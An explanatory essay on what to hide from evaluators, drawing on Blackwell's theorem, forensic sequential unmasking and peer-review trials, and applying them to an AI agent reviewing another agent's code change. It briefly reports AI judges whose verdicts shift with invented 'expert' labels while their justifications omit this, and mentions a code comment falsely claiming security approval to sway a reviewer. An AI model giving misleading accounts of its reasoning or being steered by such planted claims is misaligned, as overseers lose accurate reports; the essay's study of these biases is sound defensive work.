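# What to hide from a reviewer and what to show: blinding and context in human and AI evaluation

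## What blinding an evaluator does, and when it helps

Blinding an evaluator means withholding certain information so that it cannot affect the evaluator's verdict. Many academic journals remove authors' names from manuscripts before review. Orchestras have candidates audition behind a screen, and some forensic laboratories keep a defendant's alibi from the analyst who compares the fingerprints. The question of what to withhold now also arises whenever one AI system checks another's work.

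Suppose an AI coding agent has rewritten the code that stores customers' card details for an online shop, and a second agent must approve the change before it goes live. The second agent could receive only the diff (the lines added and removed), or it could also receive the name of the model that wrote the change, that model's message explaining why the change is safe, the full log of its work, and a comment from an earlier reviewer who liked the previous version. Someone, most likely an engineer writing a prompt, decides which of these the second agent sees.

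*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a different practice at Anthropic, where the team that builds the coding tool Claude Code typically has a second agent read the diff in a fresh session, without seeing the conversation in which the first agent did the work. According to course slides from the University of Texas at Austin, this might help because an agent that reviews its own change in the same conversation still has its earlier choices in front of it, and "agreement is the easy continuation". The slides add that a new session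 is independent of the old one but no more capable.

The proposer is the person or AI system that produces the work, here the agent that wrote the shop's change. The evaluator, or reviewer, judges the work, here the agent that must approve the change. The artefact is the work itself without any commentary, here the diff. Provenance is where the work came from, including its author, the author's institution or model, and how it was made. The rationale is the explanation that the proposer writes for the reviewer. An evaluator can err by accepting bad work (a false approval) or by refusing good work (a false rejection). For the shop, a false approval might expose card numbers, while a false rejection might waste an afternoon, so a disclosure rule can be worth having even if it makes one error less frequent and the other more frequent.

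An AI reviewer is usually a large language model used as a judge. It receives a prompt containing the work and some criteria, and returns a score, a choice between candidates or an approval, often with a short justification. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the method's spread to the cost of human evaluation, and lists recurring biases, including sensitivity to an answer's length and its position in the prompt. Blinding such a reviewer is mechanically easy because most of its information about the case is text that somebody chose to include.

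The separation of proposer from evaluator in AI systems owes something to Eric Drexler's open agency model. It replaces a single opaque agent that does everything with some models that generate diverse plans, others that criticise and help select them, and others that carry them out. Drexler divides the work by role, and the same large model could fill every role.

### Why hiding information needs a special reason

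A theorem in *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) seems to imply that blinding should do no good. The paper adopts a definition in which one source of evidence is more informative than a second if, whatever the decision and the losses from getting it wrong, a decision-maker can attain with the first source any expected loss attainable with the second. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the second source's evidence could be produced from the first's by a process that has no further connection with the truth, such as adding random noise.

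Deleting a line is a process of that kind. Striking out the name of the model that wrote the shop's code change turns the complete file into the blinded file. An evaluator with the complete file can always ignore the name, and so can do at least as well as an evaluator who never had it. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, states that for anyone who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule and then maximises expected payoff, a more informative source never yields a lower expected payoff, whatever the decision problem.

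The guarantee holds only on average. A distinguished author can submit a bad paper, and a reviewer who sensibly relied on the author's name will misjudge that paper.

It also assumes that the evaluator uses the information correctly and that the work is the same whatever the evaluator will see. Blinding can help when either assumption fails. An evaluator may give the information the wrong weight, or early information may influence how they read later evidence. Proposers may also behave differently when they know their reputation will count.

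### Giving reputation the wrong weight

A small calculation shows how wrong the weight given to reputation has to be for blinding to help. Suppose the true quality of a piece of work, q, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Reading the work gives the evaluator a signal x, equal to q plus noise with variance 1. The author's reputation gives another signal r, equal to q plus independent noise with variance 4. Reputation is therefore evidence of quality, but much weaker evidence than reading the work.

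A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its noise. The reading has precision 1 and the reputation has precision 0.25. The evaluator's prior knowledge of how quality varies also has precision 1. The best estimate of q is an average of the prior mean and the signals, each weighted by its precision, and its mean squared error is one divided by the total precision. A blinded evaluator has only the prior and the reading, so the total precision is 2 and the error is 0.50. An evaluator who also sees the reputation and weighs it correctly has a total precision of 2.25 and an error of 0.44. This small improvement is an example of Blackwell's result.

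If the evaluator treats reputation as though its precision were p, the estimate becomes (x + pr)/(2 + p). Subtracting q leaves an error of (−q + e + pu)/(2 + p), where e is the noise in the reading and u is the noise in the reputation. The variables q, e and u are independent, with variances 1, 1 and 4, so the mean squared error is (2 + 4p²)/(2 + p)².

| Precision the evaluator gives to reputation (p) | Multiple of the true value | Mean squared error |
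|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 4/7, about 0.57 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 1 (trusted as much as the reading) | 4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.13 |

Setting the formula equal to 0.50 gives 7p² = 4p, so blinding produces the lower error once p exceeds 4/7, about 2.3 times the true value. An evaluator who gives the name twice its proper weight is therefore still better off knowing it. Trusting reputation as much as the reading raises the error above the blinded level by three times as much as correct use of reputation would have lowered it. At eight times the proper weight, the evaluator would do better to ignore both the reading and the name and call every submission average, which has an error of 1.

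The threshold depends on the quality of the evidence. If A is the combined precision of the prior and the reading, and t is the true precision of reputation, the same algebra puts the break-even weight at 2At/(A − t), which is 2A/(A − t) times the correct weight. When t is less than A, that multiple is always above two. It is close to two when the reading is very precise, and it grows as reputation becomes nearly as informative as the prior and the reading combined. When t is at least as large as A, blinding is never better, however much the evaluator overweights reputation. Mild bias is therefore a poor reason to hide something, at least when the goal is to minimize squared error.

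In approval decisions, even a small overreaction to information about the proposer can leave the evaluator worse off than having no information. Whitmeyer gives an example with two possible states and two actions that fits the code change. The change is good or bad with equal probability. Rejecting it yields 0, approving a good change yields 20 and approving a bad one yields −30, so the evaluator should approve only if the probability that the change is good exceeds 3/5. Suppose a favourable report on the proposer raises that probability to 9/16, and an unfavourable one lowers it to zero. A correct evaluator rejects either way and gets 0, the same as with no report. An evaluator who overreacts to the favourable report by about six percentage points, moving to 5/8, approves the change. The true expected payoff of that approval is 20 × 9/16 − 30 × 7/16, or about −1.9.

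An evaluator who underreacts to information, moving their beliefs in the right direction but less far than Bayes' rule would, may miss opportunities but can never do worse with some information than with none. Whitmeyer reports this result from earlier work by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri. For an evaluator who overreacts, however, there is always some decision in which having the information causes an arbitrarily large loss. A case for blinding therefore has to show that evaluators overreact to a piece of information, not just that they handle it badly.

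*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested old AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, as judges by attaching invented labels such as "human" or "expert" to answers and then swapping them. The verdicts shifted with the labels, but the judges' written justifications almost never mentioned them. This shows that the judges gave some weight to an answer's stated source, but not that they gave it too much, because favoring an "expert" answer might be reasonable when a judge has no way to tell that the label is invented. The result also suggests that a reviewer's explanations can't be used to estimate that weight. Repeating the review won't settle the question either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of many judge models, found that judges that return the same verdict on repeated runs often have a severe position bias.

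### Colouring what comes afterwards

In the calculation above, the evaluator reads the work honestly and errs only in combining the information. Early information can also do harm more subtly, by changing how the evaluator reads the work. *No Peeking* (Ballantyne and Celniker, 2024), a philosophical essay on peer review, describes a reviewer whose dislike of a study's results affects their assessment of its methods. The reviewer would sincerely report that the methods looked weak. Psychologists and economists use the term confirmatory bias for interpreting new evidence as support for what one already thinks. Whitmeyer includes a standard model of this bias among the ways of updating for which Blackwell's guarantee fails.

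Using the same numbers, suppose that seeing the reputation shifts the evaluator's reading a fraction k of the way from x towards r. The evaluator treats the result as an independent reading and combines it with the reputation, using the weights that would be correct if it were independent. Reputation then counts twice, once directly and once through the reading. The mean squared error is (2.25 + 5k²)/5.06. This is 0.44 when k is zero, as before. It rises to 0.51 when k is a quarter, which is slightly worse than blind, and to 0.69 when k is a half.

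This evaluator's stated weights are correct. Telling it to "give the author's reputation only a little weight" wouldn't fix the problem, because it already does that. The reputation distorts what feels to the evaluator like direct observation of the work. A better instruction might help if it changed how the evaluator reads the work, but it is more reliable to have the evaluator read the work and record a judgement before learning the author's reputation, which is the idea behind two-stage review.

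This distinction is harder to draw for a language model, because it receives the prompt as one text and an outside observer can't easily separate how it reads that text from how it weighs it. An engineer can still control what is in the prompt when the model produces its assessment, which is enough for the argument to hold.

### Changing what proposers do

Even an unbiased evaluator may do better with less information if proposers respond to what the evaluator knows. Blackwell's result that extra information can't hurt a decision-maker assumes the work is fixed. It doesn't apply when the disclosure rule affects how much care proposers put into their work, because the submissions then differ.

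Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, model the choice between blind and informed review. An agent of high or low ability works on a project, and an evaluator receives an imperfect signal of its quality. The evaluator decides in advance whether to see the agent's ability, but cannot commit in advance to a standard of acceptance. Under informed review, the evaluator therefore sets whatever standard seems best once the project arrives, and asks less of agents known to be able. Compared with the ideal policy, which would balance picking good projects against encouraging effort, this standard is too lenient for high-ability agents and too stringent for low-ability ones. This weakens the incentive to work hard, because high-ability agents can get modest work accepted and extra effort may hardly improve the chances of low-ability agents.

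Blind review holds everyone to the same standard, which often improves incentives, but it also discards information that would have helped in choosing projects. In the model, the evaluator prefers blind review when the pool contains mostly high-ability agents, when agents value acceptance highly, or when the quality signal is precise, and prefers informed review in the opposite conditions. Precision had a similar effect in the reputation example, where a more precise reading lowered the amount of overweighting at which blinding became worthwhile, although the mechanism there did not involve effort.

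Droege (2019), in *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*, models an evaluator who is biased against a group of applicants and can choose to hold auditions blind. Above a certain level of bias, the evaluator prefers a blind audition because it gives only high-ability applicants a strong incentive to make an effort. A very able woman applying for the job would also prefer a blind audition. A prejudiced evaluator may therefore choose blinding without a fair-minded person having to impose it.

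It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI proposers. Taylor and Yildirim had academic referees and criminal trials in mind, where people care about the outcome and plan for it. A coding agent that nobody will retrain has no career to protect, so its effort on the shop's code probably does not depend on whether the reviewer will see its name. But the incentive argument does apply during training, even if the model has no ambitions. If developers reward a model for winning approval, and the reviewer is lenient towards that model's label, training will tend to reinforce work that is just good enough for a lenient reviewer.

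### The objection from context, and blinding by default

A long-standing objection to blinding in academic reviewing is that reviewers find it harder to judge a paper comprehensively when they don't know who wrote it. *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing* (Snodgrass, 2006) records this complaint about double-blind review, in which neither authors nor reviewers learn who the others are, along with complaints that it has little effect and is onerous to run. The main argument it gives in favour is fairness, which requires the verdict to depend on whether the paper is correct, insightful and an advance, not on who wrote it.

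The objection has some merit, because a reviewer who knows the laboratory may know that its instrument had a fault last year, or that the paper is one step in a longer programme that explains an odd choice of method. Software reviewers also complain of missing context. In the survey that Kerner describes, only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system and how much would break if it went wrong. But those reviewers lack knowledge of the surrounding code and the purpose of the change, and a name would be a poor substitute for either. Often the solution is to give reviewers the missing facts directly, such as the instrument's fault, and leave the name out.

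Ballantyne and Celniker go further and argue that blinding should be the default. They call information task-relevant if it is good evidence for answering the reviewer's assigned question, and task-irrelevant if it is not. Under their norm of presumptive blinding, reviewers should not see task-irrelevant information unless someone shows that hiding it has a significant downside. They think good intentions are not enough protection because people are bad at noticing their own biases, so it is safer to withhold the information than to ask reviewers to disregard it. They claim that blinding makes review more impartial, meaning that similar cases are treated alike, and gives outsiders more reason to trust it, but they acknowledge that impartial reviewers can still be wrong.

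Ballantyne and Celniker also raise the puzzle about information as an objection to their own view. If 95% of an author's past papers were good, and a reviewer reading blind told good papers from bad less reliably than that, going by the track record would give better decisions than the blind reading. They accept this but deny that reviewers are ever in a position to use a track record this way. A reviewer would have to know that the record was a reliable guide to the paper under review, but topics, techniques and co-authors change, and scientists sometimes coast after a promotion. And the public record consists of published papers, so an author's failures are mostly invisible. The two also cite a field study of conference submissions, *Blinded versus unblinded review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2023), in which reviewers who saw the names favoured some groups of authors, yet their scores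 predicted later publication about as well as blind scores did.

From this they conclude that a track record is task-irrelevant in practice, whatever its value in theory. That seems too quick, because whether a track record is good evidence depends on who is using it, which has to be tested and can't be settled by a definition. In the reputation example, the same signal improves the verdict of an evaluator who gives it up to about twice its proper weight and harms the verdict of one who gives it four times as much. Their argument does support hiding a piece of information as a starting point when nobody has measured how reviewers use it and there are grounds to suspect that they overuse it.

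Their practical points are also weaker for AI proposers than for scientists. They remark that each new paper by a researcher differs from the last, whereas two widgets from one machine are the same. A fixed version of a model, repeatedly given one kind of task, is much more like the machine. Its operator can log every proposal, including the rejected ones, so the record need not contain only successes. The same doubts apply to a new version or an unfamiliar task, but an organisation with such a log may have a track record worth using.

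The reviewer does not necessarily need to see this information, because an editor can use it instead. Snodgrass notes that under double-blind review, the editor-in-chief still receives the authors' names on a separate cover sheet. Ballantyne and Celniker use the same separation to answer critics who say that blinding conceals self-plagiarism and conflicts of interest: software can compare a manuscript with a database before review starts, and an editor can check for conflicts after the blind verdict and before acceptance. An editor can also take track records into account after the blind review. In the reputation example, an editor who takes the blind reader's estimate and then adds the reputation at its correct weight of 0.25 gets the full benefit of both, with an error of 0.44.

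## Sorting information by what the judgement needs

The first step in setting a disclosure rule is to write down the exact question the evaluator must answer. For the online shop's code change, the question might be "Does this change do what the task asks, without breaking the rest of the system or exposing card details?" The engineer then lists everything the reviewing agent could see and marks what is task-relevant for that question.

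Which information is relevant depends on the question the agent is asked. If it is deciding whether the shop should release the change tonight, the deadline and the cost of delay are relevant, but neither affects whether the code is correct. An agent that answers both questions at once has a legitimate reason to think about the deadline while it judges the code. It is cleaner to ask the agent only about the code and leave the release decision to a person who knows the deadline.

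Forensic scientists have worked out this kind of sorting in some detail, partly because of a famous mistake.

### The mistakes behind the method

After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI fingerprint examiners said they were "100%" certain that a print from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer in Oregon. Their error led to the arrest of an innocent man. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways in which information may have misled the examiners. A database search had already ranked Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each alone, and they knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list. The colleagues who verified the match knew what the first examiner had concluded.

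The side-by-side comparison allowed circular reasoning. A crime-scene print is often smudged or incomplete, and an examiner who has just studied the suspect's print may start to see its features in the smudge. The US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that this method probably contributed to the error.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the Mayfield case in an experiment. Five fingerprint experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, had agreed to be tested sometime in the next 12 months without knowing when. A colleague then gave each of them a pair of prints, saying it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. Each pair actually came from a real case in which the same expert had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed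 that all five pairs matched. The five participants were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One declared a match again, three declared a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The study had no comparison group that re-judged old cases without the story, so some of the reversals might be ordinary inconsistency. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, measured that inconsistency under conditions designed to minimise bias. According to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, the same examiner reached a different conclusion about the same prints 10% of the time. If each of Dror's five experts had independently had a 10% chance of reversing, four or more would reverse in about one in 2,000 experiments. The baseline for these particular prints could have been higher,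 but it would have to be much higher to explain the result.

The story was also unusually strong. An expert who believed it had an excellent reason to doubt the match, since the FBI had publicly admitted the error. The mistake was to report that doubt as a finding from the prints. Weaker suggestions have had smaller effects. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recounts another experiment, in which examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, not far above the 10% baseline. Dror and his co-authors also mention earlier experiments in which an emotional story affected students' judgements of ambiguous prints but had minimal effect when the answer was clear.

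The experiment in the facial recognition paper gives cleaner evidence that such information does harm. Participants looked for a perpetrator among three faces supposedly returned by a search, and the researchers randomly chose which person to describe as having committed similar crimes before. Participants thought that person looked more like the perpetrator and picked them more often. All the people pictured were presumably innocent, yet 57% of participants identified one of them as the perpetrator.

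### Linear Sequential Unmasking

Keeping a confession or a watch list from a fingerprint examiner is simple, because the examiner doesn't need either. The suspect's own print is a harder case, as it can bias the examiner but the examiner can't make a comparison without it. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure for such cases called Linear Sequential Unmasking. Its terms are the trace, meaning the mark from the crime scene, and the reference material, meaning the sample from a known person. The examiner works in this order:

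1. Analyse the trace alone and document what it shows.
2. Record how confident that analysis is, perhaps with a colour for each feature: green for certain, yellow for less certain, red for questionable.
3. Look at the reference material and compare it with the trace.
4. Revise the first analysis if necessary, but only within set limits, and document every change.

The limits were the main addition to sequential unmasking, a 2008 procedure that let examiners change their first analysis as much as they liked if they documented what they changed. Dror and colleagues objected that documentation makes a biased change easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They didn't want to forbid changes either, because the reference material sometimes helps examiners notice a real oversight.

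They suggested several compromises. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features to the first analysis but not delete any. It could also make the limit depend on recorded confidence, so that an examiner could revise a tentative observation fairly easily, but reversing a confident one might require a blind check by a second examiner or be prohibited. If the confidence ratings show early on that most of the first analysis is tentative, several examiners could analyse the trace independently and agree on what it shows before any of them sees the suspect's print.

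An engineer could copy this arrangement for the shop. The reviewing agent would read the code change, list any defects with its confidence in each, and only then read the author's explanation. If the explanation led it to withdraw a defect it had listed with high confidence, a second agent that had not read the explanation would check that defect.

According to *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working in this linear order at least partly in response to the inspector general's findings about Mayfield.

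### Three criteria and a worksheet

Linear Sequential Unmasking was meant for comparisons, such as of fingerprints, handwriting or bullets. Many forensic tasks have no suspect's sample to hold back. In 2021 Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, intended for any forensic decision. The examiner still starts with the evidence itself. Three criteria then determine the order of everything else:

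- Biasing power is how strongly the information might push the examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on the beliefs and knowledge of the person reading it.
- Relevance is how essential it is to the task.

Information that is less biasing, more objective and more relevant comes earlier, and completely irrelevant information stays out. *Operation Makalu air crash* (Dahal, Chaudhary and Agrawal, 2022) applies these criteria to identifying crash victims from their teeth. Records of a missing person's fillings and crowns are essential and should come before a history of gum disease. A photograph is usually more objective than a dental chart. Asking a family whether the deceased had a particular tooth removed is strongly biasing because it suggests the answer.

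Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a laboratory worksheet. For each piece of information, the user notes its source and rates its biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance from 1 to 5, with lower ratings being better. The user then explains the ratings and writes down how to limit any harm. Ideally, a case manager, who does not judge the evidence, completes the worksheet before anything reaches the examiner.

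The authors suggest ratings based on experiments in 16 forensic fields. A sample from the crime scene gets 1 for biasing power, 3 for subjectivity and 1 for irrelevance. A suspect's confession gets 5, 3 and 5. Knowing which side in a trial hired the expert gets 4, 1 and 5, because that fact is objective but irrelevant to the expert's task. Another examiner's opinion of the same evidence gets 4, 3 and 5, because a second examiner is meant to provide an independent check.

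Some information is both useful and biasing, and the worksheet allows options besides showing or hiding it. For example, a fingerprint database ranks candidates by similarity, and the examiner may need that ranking even though it can influence them. The authors suggest that a colleague run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner judges them in random order, then sees the ranking and must justify any change of mind.

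The worksheet has no formula for combining the three ratings. Laboratories may set cut-off values above which an examiner never sees an item, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues do not specify the values and recommend basing them on experiments where possible. Two careful people could therefore fill in the same worksheet and reach different rules, though they could see which rating they disagreed about.

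### Experts who need the history

The expanded method applies to forensic doctors, some of whom cannot do their job without knowing what happened. The doctor who performed the autopsy on George Floyd declined to watch the video of his arrest beforehand, saying that this would avoid bias. A police officer had knelt on Floyd's neck for nine minutes. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease, but no overt airway injury consistent with strangulation. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a *Letter to the Editor* about Dror and Kukucka's paper, use this case to show how badly withholding context can go wrong. They argue that an investigation of a death in custody must start with the circumstances before it, and that nobody should hide those circumstances at any point. They say Dror and Kukucka had themselves acknowledged that sequential unmasking might impede such an investigation.

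Freeman and Strömmer would still consider hiding the race of the people involved. To find out which details are likely to bias a ruling, they propose imagining the case with some details changed and the other facts the same. Suppose a large, muscular Black man had knelt on the neck of a slight white woman in handcuffs until she died. If that would obviously be a homicide, the people's identities should not change the ruling in Floyd's case. An engineer can test an AI reviewer in the same way by putting a different author's name on identical code.

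*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) shows how much people who work in death investigation rely on such context. The study gave 252 of them four cases, each a death from a single gunshot wound. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but the accompanying history and scene photographs pointed either to suicide or to homicide. With the suicide context, participants gave 153 final verdicts of suicide and 25 of homicide. With the homicide context, they gave 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide.

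A competent investigator should reach different verdicts on the suicide and homicide stories, so the gap is not a measure of bias. In one case, a security guard had shot a coworker and then met police officers outside. In the suicide version, she exchanged fire with the officers, who lost sight of her and then heard a single shot. In the homicide version, they shot her as she began to raise her gun. With only the photographs, the investigators did poorly. In the second case, 23 chose suicide, 20 homicide and one accident, while 23 could not decide. In the fourth case, 46 of the 63 who answered chose homicide and nobody chose suicide, although the same photographs were compatible with a suicide story that many participants later accepted.

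Experts also disagree about what counts as relevant. The New Republic describes an earlier study in which Dror and colleagues gave 133 medical examiners the same autopsy findings for a child. Half read that the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and the other half read that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. The groups differed in how often they ruled the death an accident or a homicide, which the researchers attributed to irrelevant, non-medical information. Nearly 90 professionals issued a rebuttal demanding a retraction, The Baltimore Banner reports. Race and caretaker changed together, so the design can't separate their effects. The caretaker's identity doesn't help an examiner describe the injuries, but it might be evidence of whether they were accidental. Its relevance therefore depends on which of these two judgements the examiner is supposed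 to make, and a rule that refers only to information relevant to "the case" doesn't specify that.

A broader argument for showing experts everything is that an examiner who considers the confession as well as the fingerprint will probably be right more often about who left the print. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) examines this argument with a statistical model of fingerprint examiners. In models of this type, the examiner declares a match when two prints are similar enough, and outside information can raise or lower the threshold for similarity.

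In a simplified example with invented numbers, similarity scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 for prints from different fingers and 3 for prints from the same finger. An examiner who declares a match above 2 catches 84% of true matches and wrongly declares a match for 2.3% of pairs from different fingers. A declared match is therefore 37 times as likely when the prints really match as when they don't. If a confession leads the examiner to lower the threshold to 1, the rates become 98% and 16%, and the ratio drops to about 6. The jurors still hear "match", but it is now much weaker evidence. They also hear about the confession separately, so they count it twice.

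The same could happen at the shop. Suppose the engineer who makes the final decision knows that the author's past changes were reliable. If the reviewing agent has already relaxed its standard for the same reason, its approval is weaker evidence than it seems. It is therefore useful to ask whether somebody later in the process will take a given item into account anyway.

### Whether delay is enough

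Showing an item later is a compromise, and the evidence that it protects the final verdict is weak. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested it with 308 people, most with no experience of the task. Participants used a standard checklist to estimate the risk that a fictional man convicted of rape would reoffend. They learned that the correct score was below average, then said whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same. Some also read details that the checklist didn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

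Among participants who never saw those details, 48% departed from the score, nearly always upwards. The share was 76% among those who saw the details before the checklist and 72% among those who saw them after it. The statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that the delay made no difference.

In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) summarise and answer a critique by Kukucka and Quigley-McBride. One of the critique's objections was that the experiment postponed irrelevant information, whereas LSU-E recommends excluding it. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that psychologists assessing offenders usually have to consider the whole file and have little guidance about which parts matter. Both points seem fair. The experiment left out documented changes and used lay people, so it is poor evidence against LSU-E as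 a whole, but it is reasonable evidence against postponing an irrelevant item because nobody wants to argue about excluding it.

The gunshot study gives another reason for caution, because context seems to have influenced people more when they saw it last. According to the study's published counts, 68% of final answers in the suicide groups were suicide when the context came last, against 45% when it came first. In the homicide groups, 80% were homicide when the context came last, against 59% when it came first. These percentages are rough because many participants skipped answers, but the differences are sizeable, even though the study suggests that order has little or no effect when context is as powerful as it was in those cases. The context was relevant, so giving it more weight wasn't necessarily an error. Still, the results suggest that the most recent information can carry extra weight,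 whatever the person concluded before.

Delaying an item reliably preserves a first judgement made without it. This helps only if somebody compares that judgement with the final one or limits how far the evaluator can depart from it.

### What an AI code reviewer misses without the repository

Code review provides evidence that hiding too much can also cause errors. OpenAI trained a reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier attempts had given the model only the diff, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This was fastest, but the model often missed how the change interacted with the rest of the codebase.

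With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, found many important problems in recent changes to popular open-source projects, but it also made many incorrect comments. When the team gave it access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

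Making a reviewer stricter normally catches more bad work but also rejects more good work. Context can reduce both kinds of error, as the shop's code shows. Suppose the diff changes the format in which the system stores card numbers. Every line looks fine, but a file outside the diff hides card numbers in the logs and recognises only the old format. A reviewer who saw only the diff would approve the change and expose card numbers in the logs. Now suppose the diff contains a function that doesn't check its input, because the code that calls it has already done so. The same reviewer might reject the change over a problem that doesn't exist.

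Trębacz and colleagues added repository access and code execution together, so their comparison can't show how much each contributed. They were also describing their own company's product. Their figures from actual use are encouraging but don't compare reviewers with and without context. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes.

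They also point out that reviewers differ in what they know about the task. During training, an automated checker can have extra information about what the code is supposed to do, but a reviewer in everyday use often has to guess the developer's intention from an incomplete description. Reviewers therefore need a clear task statement as much as they need the repository.

All of this is consistent with the fingerprint experiments. The repository is part of what the code has to work with, whereas a watch list or a colleague's verdict gives the reviewer a reason to expect a particular answer.

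### Ten items sorted for the shop's reviewer

The forensic worksheet can be adapted for the agent reviewing the shop's change. The agent has to judge whether the change does what the task asks without breaking the system or exposing card details. As before, 1 is the best rating and 5 the worst. The ratings are judgements that an engineer could reasonably make, not measurements.

The agent never sees items with an irrelevance rating of 4 or 5. Of the remaining items, it first sees those with a biasing power below 3. It sees the others after it has recorded the defects it found and a provisional verdict.

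| Item | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task statement | 2 | 3 | 1 | First |
| Acceptance tests | 2 | 1 | 1 | First |
| The change | 2 | 3 | 1 | First |
| Repository | 2 | 2 | 1 | First |
| Author's test logs | 3 | 1 | 2 | Later |
| Author's explanation | 4 | 4 | 2 | Later |
| Author's stated confidence | 4 | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Author's identity | 4 | 3 | 4 | Never |
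| Earlier review | 4 | 3 | 5 | Never |
| Deadline | 3 | 1 | 5 | Never |

The ratings for the first four items depend on where the items come from. The task statement should be the original request, because an author who summarises it may adjust it to fit the solution. Acceptance tests belong in the first group if somebody else wrote them before the work began. If the author wrote them, they are part of the work under review and may test only what the author remembered to handle. The change itself can include attempts to persuade the reviewer, such as a code comment that the security team has approved this method. An engineer could strip out all comments, but ordinary ones help a reviewer understand the code, so it may be better to remove only claims about approval.

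The repository often includes a history of who made each change and what they wrote about it, which would reveal the author's identity and perhaps the earlier review. Withholding the whole repository would bring back the errors that OpenAI found, so the engineer can give the agent a copy of the current files without the history.

It is less clear when the agent should see test logs. They are objective and relevant, but passed tests also strongly suggest that the code is fine, much as a database ranking suggests a fingerprint match. If the agent can run the tests itself, it loses little by seeing the author's logs later, when it can investigate any difference between the two sets of results. If it can't run code, it should probably see the logs from the start.

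The author's stated confidence and identity score 4 rather than 5 for irrelevance because either could be informative if somebody had checked it against past results. Whoever has done that check can use the information outside the review, for instance by sending an unreliable author's changes to two reviewers. The deadline goes to whoever decides on the release.

The earlier review in this example is a favourable comment on a previous version, so it is little evidence about the current code. If the review had listed specific defects and the agent also had to check whether the author had fixed them, the engineer could add the defects to the task statement and leave out the earlier reviewer's verdict.

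The author's explanation is the item most likely to contain a fact the agent needs from the start. For example, the change might look odd because the shop's payment provider requires an unusual date format. The engineer can confirm that requirement in the provider's documentation and put it in the task statement, while keeping the author's argument that the change is safe in the later group.

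## Hiding the author's name from human reviewers

The rating of 4 for the irrelevance of the author's identity was a judgement about how useful a name is to a reviewer. Experimenters have tested this with human reviewers by giving them the same kind of work, showing the author's name to some and hiding it from others. Academic journals ran several early trials in the 1990s, and Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, consider the evidence from them inconclusive. Editors at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* thought blinded reviewers wrote better reports, but in a later trial at the *BMJ*, blinded reviewers found no more of the eight weaknesses that researchers had planted in a paper.

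Editors want better reviewer reports so that they can accept better papers. Testing whether blinding helps them do so requires following the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones.

### A conference that reviewed every paper both ways

*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) reports an experiment at Cosyne, an annual conference on computational neuroscience. In late 2019, Uchida randomly assigned the conference's 245 reviewers to see authors' names on all their papers or on none. Two reviewers from each group scored each of the 657 submissions from 1 to 10. They read a title, a 300-word description and a two-page explanation, but never the full paper. The scores determined which papers the conference accepted. Reviewers knew that the conference was using both kinds of review, but not that this was an experiment.

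Since both kinds of reviewer judged the same submissions, a difference between their average scores shows the effect of the names.

| Applicant | Average score with names | Average score without names |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| From a top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| From a lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Hiding the names barely changed the scores of students or of people from lower-ranked institutions. Its main effect was to lower everyone else's scores. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a similar pattern at a computer science conference, where the lowest-ranked third of research groups got no higher ratings under blind review. One possible explanation is that reviewers rate famous researchers higher because of their names, and treat everyone else as more or less anonymous even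 when names are shown.

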